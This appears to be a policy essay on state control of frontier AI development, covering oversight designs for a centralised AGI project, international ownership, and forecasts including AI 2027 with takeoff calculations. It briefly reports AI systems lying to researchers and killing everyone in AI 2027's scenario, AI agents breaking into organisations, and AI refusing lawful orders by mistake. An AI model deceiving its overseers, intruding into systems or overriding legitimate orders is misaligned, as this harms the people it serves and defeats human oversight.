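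The hardest problem is who decides what the law means. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers advised the CIA that it could lawfully waterboard prisoners, so an AI that deferred to the executive's lawyers would have helped the CIA do so. An AI that made its own legal judgements could overrule elected officials. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan accept that a duty to build such agents might conflict with the president's power to interpret the law. Laws can also serve a dictator. In March 1933 the German parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's government make laws without it, after the Nazis had arrested many of their opponents.

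The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how difficult this would be. A model that refused only unlawful orders would satisfy the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses", but the Pentagon also feared that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation. An AI that can stop a coup must be able to refuse in the middle of an operation, and it will sometimes refuse a lawful order by mistake.

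### Rules for a centralised project

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes how a US government project could limit the dangers, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter, and whenever a model showed a listed ability or the project's effective compute grew by a set factor. (Effective compute counts better software as well as more chips.) The compute trigger would matter most in a fast takeoff, because if software efficiency doubled every 12 days, at least seven doublings could pass between quarterly reports.

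Urgent warnings would use a separate channel, modelled on one that American intelligence agencies have used since 1959. According to a declassified CIA history, the American channel cut the time that critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. Staff who disagreed with a decision could have someone argue their case anonymously, and the project would have to resolve the dispute instead of just recording it.

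Under Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal, both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. At set checkpoints, the project could continue only if its staff made a positive case that the next stage was safe. A board of technical experts, with authority from Congress, could block the training of a new model or an expansion of what AI systems may do without permission. It would also limit how much AI could speed up the project's research. Separate teams would audit the project and estimate the risk of catastrophe, while others would follow foreign projects and develop ways to verify a treaty. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a plan in case someone inside the project tries to seize power.

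These rules would probably work well against accidents and overconfidence, but less well against a president who wanted to break them. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has widened presidents' power to dismiss the heads of agencies that Congress meant to be independent, so a president might be able to fire the board. Forethought makes the same objection to all such checks on a single project, arguing that it is hard to say what would stop the project from ignoring them once it had enormous power.

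### Congress and the courts

Congress can refuse money, demand documents and pass laws, but secrecy makes this harder. For the most sensitive covert operations, a president can choose to inform only eight members of Congress, who cannot freely discuss what they hear with experts or colleagues. Stronger oversight of a secret programme is possible. From 1946 to 1977 a joint committee of Congress supervised atomic energy with its own expert staff, and the law required officials to keep the committee "fully and currently informed".

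Courts have often deferred to claims of secrecy. After a military aircraft crashed in 1948, the widows of three civilians on board asked for the accident report. The Air Force said the report contained military secrets, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the claim without any judge reading it. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and revealed little about secret equipment.

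Courts are also slow. The Washington appeals court ruled on Anthropic's exclusion about seven months after the Pentagon announced it. On the accelerating path, software would double less than twice in the first seven months, but according to the equation, all the doublings after the tenth would take about five weeks in total. Even if practical limits stretched that to several months, a takeoff could be over before a judge ruled on whether it was legal. Courts could help more by settling the rules in advance.

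### Several cleared projects

A government could give several developers clearances and strong security but keep them separate. Each would have the expertise to notice if another's model had a secret loyalty, and the armed forces could buy AI from more than one of them so that no single developer controlled every system. The main disadvantages are the cost of protecting several sites and the pressure on developers to race. A government could limit that pressure by requiring a central body to approve the training of much more capable models.

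Forethought also suggests stopping any developer from getting too far ahead. The leader would have to sell its competitors the weights of models that took a tenth of the effective compute of its best one. If training runs grow fivefold a year and software doubles every 4.5 months, effective compute grows about 32-fold a year. The rule would then limit the lead to

ln 10 / ln 32 ≈ 0.66 years

or about eight months. If progress sped up, the same tenfold gap would amount to a shorter time, so competitors would stay equally close in capability. The drawback is that every sale would give spies another place to steal the weights.

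Alternatively, a central project could only train and test models, then share models nearly as good as its best with companies, which would adapt and sell them. The public would get better access to AI than under a complete monopoly. But the project's leaders could stop sharing whenever they chose, whereas competing companies have to sell good products to survive.

### International ownership

Several countries could own an AI project together, which would make a coup harder because the plotters would need help from more than one government. Forethought has proposed Intelsat as a model, which would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure instead of as a weapon or a science project. Eleven countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run communications satellites. An American company, Comsat, began with 61% of the votes, but important decisions needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than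 the largest member's share. The United States could therefore block these decisions but not make them alone. More than 100 countries eventually joined, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which he describes as work in progress, William MacAskill tentatively favours a US-led international project. The United States might accept limits on its control in return for its allies' money, chips and political support. The allies would get a share of the income and some assurance that the United States would not use AGI to dominate them.

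The comparison with Intelsat is weakest if the largest member breaks the rules, because seizing an AGI project might give a country a decisive strategic advantage, whereas seizing Intelsat's satellites would have given it a telephone network. To guard against this, members could put data centres in several countries, or divide the keys to the weights so that no government could use them alone. A US-led coalition would also do little to reassure China unless China had a share of the votes or could inspect the project.

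### Public or private ownership

Supporters of public ownership point out that voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. Charles Jennings, who had run an AI company, called for nationalisation in 2023. Aschenbrenner thinks it would be reckless to leave superintelligence to a start-up, because the state has a constitution, courts and a chain of command tested over decades of controlling nuclear weapons. Sanders' proposed share tax is also meant to give the public part of the wealth that AI creates.

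The history of atomic energy supports both sides of the argument over state ownership. In 1946 Congress gave a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of nearly all American nuclear material, while private contractors ran many of the factories. This kept the bomb out of private hands and prevented generals from controlling it alone. But the commission had to promote nuclear energy as well as regulate it, and played down the danger of fallout from its bomb tests in Nevada. Congress split up the commission in 1974, partly to separate the two jobs. A state that owned its only AI developer would have the same conflict of interest.

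Opponents of state control fear a monopoly on AI by any group. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, described nine online polls in *My techno-optimism* (2023). In every poll, most respondents preferred a ten-year delay in advanced AI to a monopoly by a company, a government or an international body. His followers are not typical of the public, but the result shows that some technology enthusiasts would accept a delay to avoid a monopoly.

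Private ownership also let Anthropic refuse the Pentagon's terms and challenge the government in court. The staff of a state project could object or resign, but they would have no company to sue on their behalf. But Anthropic's unelected executives chose the limits on military use without asking voters.

Some developers seem uneasy about their own power. Altman has said that a government project might be better. Amodei told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and people making decisions about AI, but he called for regulation, not state ownership. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested an international research project modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, for the last steps towards AGI. None of them has offered to hand over his company, and such statements are easy to make while no government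 is trying to take one.

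## How do forecasts of takeoff treat the state?

Several well-known forecasters expect the US government to take over AI development, or supervise it closely, shortly before superintelligence. By early December 2026, the government had become a large customer and an occasional reviewer, but it had not merged any developers. The equations forecasters use to predict when takeoff will happen usually leave out the state, so government action could make it happen months earlier or later than they predict.

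### Aschenbrenner's government project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected an intelligence explosion to be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence by 2030. He expected the government to react much as it did to COVID in the spring of 2020, when officials first dismissed the threat and then, within weeks, shut down the country and spent more than 10% of GDP.

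| Step | When he expected it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI brings in more than $100 billion a year | 2025–2026 | Probably reached: Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of $47 billion in May |
| AI does something frightening, such as hacking critical systems | Before the project | Partly: AI agents broke into Hugging Face and other organisations |
| Scientists, executives and officials agree that superintelligence is near | Before the project | No |
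| Americans discover that China has infiltrated the leading developers | Perhaps before the project | Alleged, but without public proof |
| Washington debates a Manhattan Project for AGI | 2026–2027 | Partly: a commission proposed one in 2024, but Congress has not created it |
| The developers merge or form a joint venture | By 2027 or 2028 | No |
| Congress provides trillions of dollars | By 2027 or 2028 | No |
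| A few hundred researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | No |

AI has advanced roughly as Aschenbrenner expected, but the political steps he predicted have not followed. The break-ins led Trump to seek voluntary promises and set up a task force, which suggests that a moderate scare is not enough to start a government project, though a worse one might be. Aschenbrenner's deadline is still up to two years away, and he expected officials to be late. After Einstein's letter of August 1939, Fermi received only $6,000 for his research, and the full American effort to build a bomb began 28 months after the letter.

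Aschenbrenner's prediction is hard to grade because he did not insist on nationalisation and thought the arrangement might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. On the loosest reading, the Pentagon's agreements for classified work already qualify, although the companies still decide what to train. The merger and the secure site he predicted are much better tests.

### Tabarrok's reply

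Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and technology, replied to Aschenbrenner in July 2024. He accepted that investment in AI would grow enormously and produce AGI, and that armed forces would need it, but argued that the same reasoning would have predicted a Manhattan Project for electricity. Every tank factory depends on electricity, yet private companies developed it and still produce most of it. Steel, explosives and computing are similar.

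Tabarrok argues that a government can protect a weapon by keeping only the last stages of production secret. For example, a rival that knows how to generate electricity cannot necessarily build a stealth bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual in that the government oversees so much of their supply chain.

Tabarrok and Aschenbrenner disagree about whether AGI will be more like a finished weapon or an industrial input. Tabarrok used Aschenbrenner's own evidence that models need a lot of help to be useful. On a test of real programming problems, GPT-4 solved about 2% alone, but 14% to 23% with Devin, a product that gave it tools and a workflow. If military AI also depends on special tools and secret information, the state can guard those and buy the model from a company.

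So far the Pentagon has mostly done what Tabarrok predicted and adapted commercial models for its classified networks. But his comparison with electricity gets weaker as models need less help. Someone who stole the weights of a model that could hack by itself would have most of the weapon. The export controls on two Anthropic models in June 2026 suggest that officials already treat some models as sensitive in themselves. But the government imposed the controls without owning Anthropic, which supports Tabarrok's conclusion even if his analogy is imperfect.

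### The state in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible takeoff month by month, following two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China.

In AI 2027, China is the first to centralise its AI research. By mid-2026, export controls have left it with about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its leader decides to nationalise the research. Over the following year, the best researchers join a group led by DeepCent. The government builds a guarded development zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant and sends it more than 80% of the country's new AI chips.

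The American government moves more slowly. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows its latest model to officials, who are most interested in its hacking ability. Someone suggests nationalising the company, but the president's advisers warn that this would destroy what makes it valuable, so he only adds security requirements to its Pentagon contract. Chinese spies then steal the model in under two hours, by copying about 4% of it from each of some 25 servers.

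After the theft, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. American cyberattacks on DeepCent do little damage because China has isolated the zone's network. In May the government gives everyone who works on OpenBrain's models two months to get a security clearance. Some foreign employees lose their jobs, but research slows only a little because AI already does much of it. The same rule would slow a developer's research far more if humans were still doing most of the work.

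In the AI 2027 scenario, the White House has a plan by August 2027 to use the Defense Production Act to take other companies' data centres and give them to OpenBrain. This would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. If the computing power used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, this 2.5-fold increase equals about seven months of growth.

The story then splits into two endings after researchers find that OpenBrain's AI has been lying to them. In AI 2027's summary of the "slowdown" ending, the United States pools the leading projects' computing power and brings in outside researchers to help make the AI safe. A committee of company leaders and officials ends up in control of a superintelligence. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on, the government spreads its AI throughout the armed forces, and the AI eventually kills everyone. A merger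 would normally speed up a project, but in the slowdown ending the extra computing power makes it easier to be cautious.

### How *AI 2027* has fared

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) found that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 were on track, but measurable progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, the best score on a programming test was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

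At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of during 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the project moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Those dates may be too late, because METR has since found signs that progress at Anthropic has sped up.

The grades cover only 2025, and most of the state action in the scenario comes later. As of December 2026, there is no public evidence that China has centralised its AI research. This is not yet a clear failure of the forecast. The scenario places the Chinese project in mid-2026, about 15 months after publication, and at 65% of the scenario's pace it would come after 23 months, in about March 2027. But political decisions need not follow the pace of technology, and China's published plans still emphasise adoption.

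The American military has become involved sooner than AI 2027 forecast. AI 2027 predicted that the Pentagon would expand its contracts with OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, in late 2026, and that slow purchasing rules would hold it back. The Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies in May.

Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act also came 18 months before the fictional White House drew up its plan. ExoBrain's *weekly AI news* (2026) reports that the Pentagon gave Anthropic until the close of business on 27 February to accept unrestricted military use of Claude. The dispute was over terms of use, not pooling computing power. In the scenario, the leading developer wanted to stay on good terms with the president, whereas Anthropic refused the government's terms and took it to court.

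The theft doesn't happen until February 2027 in the story, but the story's assumption about security looks reasonable. OpenBrain reaches security level 3 on RAND's scale in 2026, which is about where assessors have reportedly placed OpenAI and Anthropic.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, also correctly identified what would draw the government in. He wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that officials would feel intense pressure to step in once AI mastered cyberwarfare. Trump's order of June 2026 uses hacking ability to decide which models the government should examine. Alexander thought AI companies would end up in the same category as uranium miners, private but sensitive, rather than being fully nationalised.

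AI 2027's largest mistake about the companies was to place OpenBrain's American competitors three to nine months behind it. The same team's grading of the scenario puts the gap between the top companies at zero to two months. With a gap that small, a president who wanted to give one company all the others' data centres would have no obvious leader to choose.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said he and his coauthors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for something so detailed. He thinks specific hypotheses are useful even when each is unlikely. The scenario has been more useful for predicting which issues would involve the state than for predicting when or on what terms the state would get involved.

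### The probability of a government-led project

The most careful published estimate of the chance that the US government will lead the decisive project is 34%. Anderson-Samways and Delaney (2025), in *The US Government’s Role in Advanced AI Development*, got this figure from a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. The estimate is for the first AI system that makes research on AI algorithms ten times as fast, assuming that someone develops it in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when training started and stopped and acquired the finished model.

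| Form of government-led project | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Nationalisation of a company during the project | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a private company | 3% |
| **Any government-led project** | **34%** |

Participants preferred the consortium partly because they thought the government would not want to pick a winner. They gave a 46% chance that the military or intelligence services would control a government-led project. Combined with the 34% chance that the government leads the project, this implies a chance of about 16% (0.34 × 0.46) that the first such system comes from a project under military or intelligence control.

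History suggested a higher figure. Among the 35 American innovations that Anderson-Samways and Delaney examined, the government led 40% of the general-purpose technologies, 57% of those with both civilian and military uses, and 78% of the very expensive projects, but only 23% of past AI developments. Weighting all five of their historical categories equally gives a predicted chance of 59%. This record weakens Tabarrok's argument from electricity, because other technologies had a different history. For example, the Pentagon paid for ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet.

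The participants' two main reasons for doubting that the government would lead were that it might prefer a supporting role and that AI might advance too quickly for officials to organise a project. Four of the eleven gave each reason. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects rapid progress to frighten the government into acting. Both views could be right if the government takes control after a company has already built the system, though the workshop's definition excludes that outcome.

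The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%, and discussion barely changed anyone's mind. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%. Anderson-Samways and Delaney also cite a 2025 forecast on the platform Metaculus that gave a 13% chance that "transformative AI" would come from a government project. The questions differ, so the gap between 13% and 34% is not purely a disagreement. But neither figure supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a government project is inevitable.

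### Three doctrines

Forecasters also disagree about what a state could achieve by taking charge. Amadori and colleagues sort these views into three doctrines, based on how fast forecasters expect AI to advance and whether they think humans can control it.

| Doctrine | Speed of progress | Control of superintelligence | Decisive strategic advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Superintelligence soon, in some forecasts between 2026 and 2029 | Its developers keep control | Goes to the first to build it |
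| Extinction | About as fast | Humans lose control | No state keeps one |
| Replacement | Slower | Humans remain in charge | Nobody gains one |

Aschenbrenner's forecast fits the dominance doctrine best. In *AI 2027*, the same takeoff leads to extinction in one ending and control by a small group in the other. Tabarrok's picture of AI as an industrial input is closest to the replacement doctrine, the view that AI will take over many human tasks without overturning the economy or the balance of power.

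The doctrines give a government different reasons to act. If dominance is right, a merger that adds a few months to its lead could justify almost any sacrifice. If extinction is right, the same merger mostly changes who loses control, and a pause is worth far more than the merger. If replacement is right, neither matters as much as how well the country uses AI. Amadori and colleagues note that many experts hedge between the doctrines. Even people who want a coalition of democracies to win the race rarely predict with confidence that it will.

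### The state as an input to a takeoff model

A model of takeoff can include a government by changing one or more of its inputs.

| State action | What changes in the model | Effect on the leader's takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Merging developers or paying for chips | Computing power jumps or grows faster | Earlier |
| Secrecy, clearances and approvals | The same staff and chips produce less research | Later |
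| Export controls and theft | The lead over the follower grows or shrinks | Little direct change |
| A pause | Progress stops or slows for a fixed time | Later |

Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* treats the state as affecting who leads in AI more than when takeoff happens. In one scenario, the United States tightens export controls and acts against distillation, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, it does neither, and Chinese companies catch up. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028 in both scenarios. It prefers the first and would benefit from the policies in it.

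Most published models of takeoff assume that nobody intervenes. Davidson and his co-authors state this assumption for their estimates of the feedback loops. For *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues estimated how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next, then shortened that time to allow for help from AI. Neither step includes a pause or a merger. The workshop's 34% is conditional on no government delaying the system beyond 2035.

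A forecaster's overall estimate can allow for state action even if the model does not. For example, a forecaster who sees a 25% chance of a six-month pause should move the average date back by about six weeks. *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts*, from a workshop by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, tried to make such judgements explicit. The organisers and a group of experts built scenarios around takeoff speed and the degree of cooperation, then wrote forecasting questions about the developments and policies that might matter most.

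### A merger and a pause

In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding was 2029. Suppose that this means 1 July 2029, 31 months after 1 December 2026, and that the forecast assumes no state action. Suppose also that, as in *AI 2027*, half of AI progress comes from more computing power and half from better software.

If the government merged three equal developers at once, the jump in computing power would be worth about eight months of growth in training runs, as calculated earlier. Since computing power accounts for only half of progress, this equals about four months of progress overall, and the date moves to March 2029. The merged project might also do software research 1.73 times as fast. Total progress would then run at 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.73, or about 1.37 times the ordinary pace, and the time needed would be

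(31 − 4) / 1.37 ≈ 20 months

A complete six-month pause simply adds six months.

| State action | Time needed | Forecast date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 months | July 2029 |
| Merger, with research no faster | 27 months | March 2029 |
| Merger, with faster research | 20 months | Late July 2028 |
| Six-month pause | 37 months | January 2030 |
| Merger with research no faster, plus pause | 33 months | September 2029 |
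| Merger with faster research, plus pause | 26 months | Late January 2029 |

A government that did both could therefore end up either two months behind the original forecast or five months ahead of it, depending on how much the merger speeds up research. If secrecy cancelled out the gain in research speed, the merger would again save only four months.

The delay from the pause is also uncertain. It would be three months instead of six if the pause stopped the growth of training runs but let software research continue. It could be even shorter if companies kept building data centres in the meantime, because the first training run afterwards could make up much of the lost growth.

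A six-month halt in progress delays the milestone by six months whenever it happens. But a jump in computing power worth four months of ordinary progress saves only about 12 days once AI is advancing ten times as fast. A government that wanted to bring takeoff forward would therefore have to merge the developers early.
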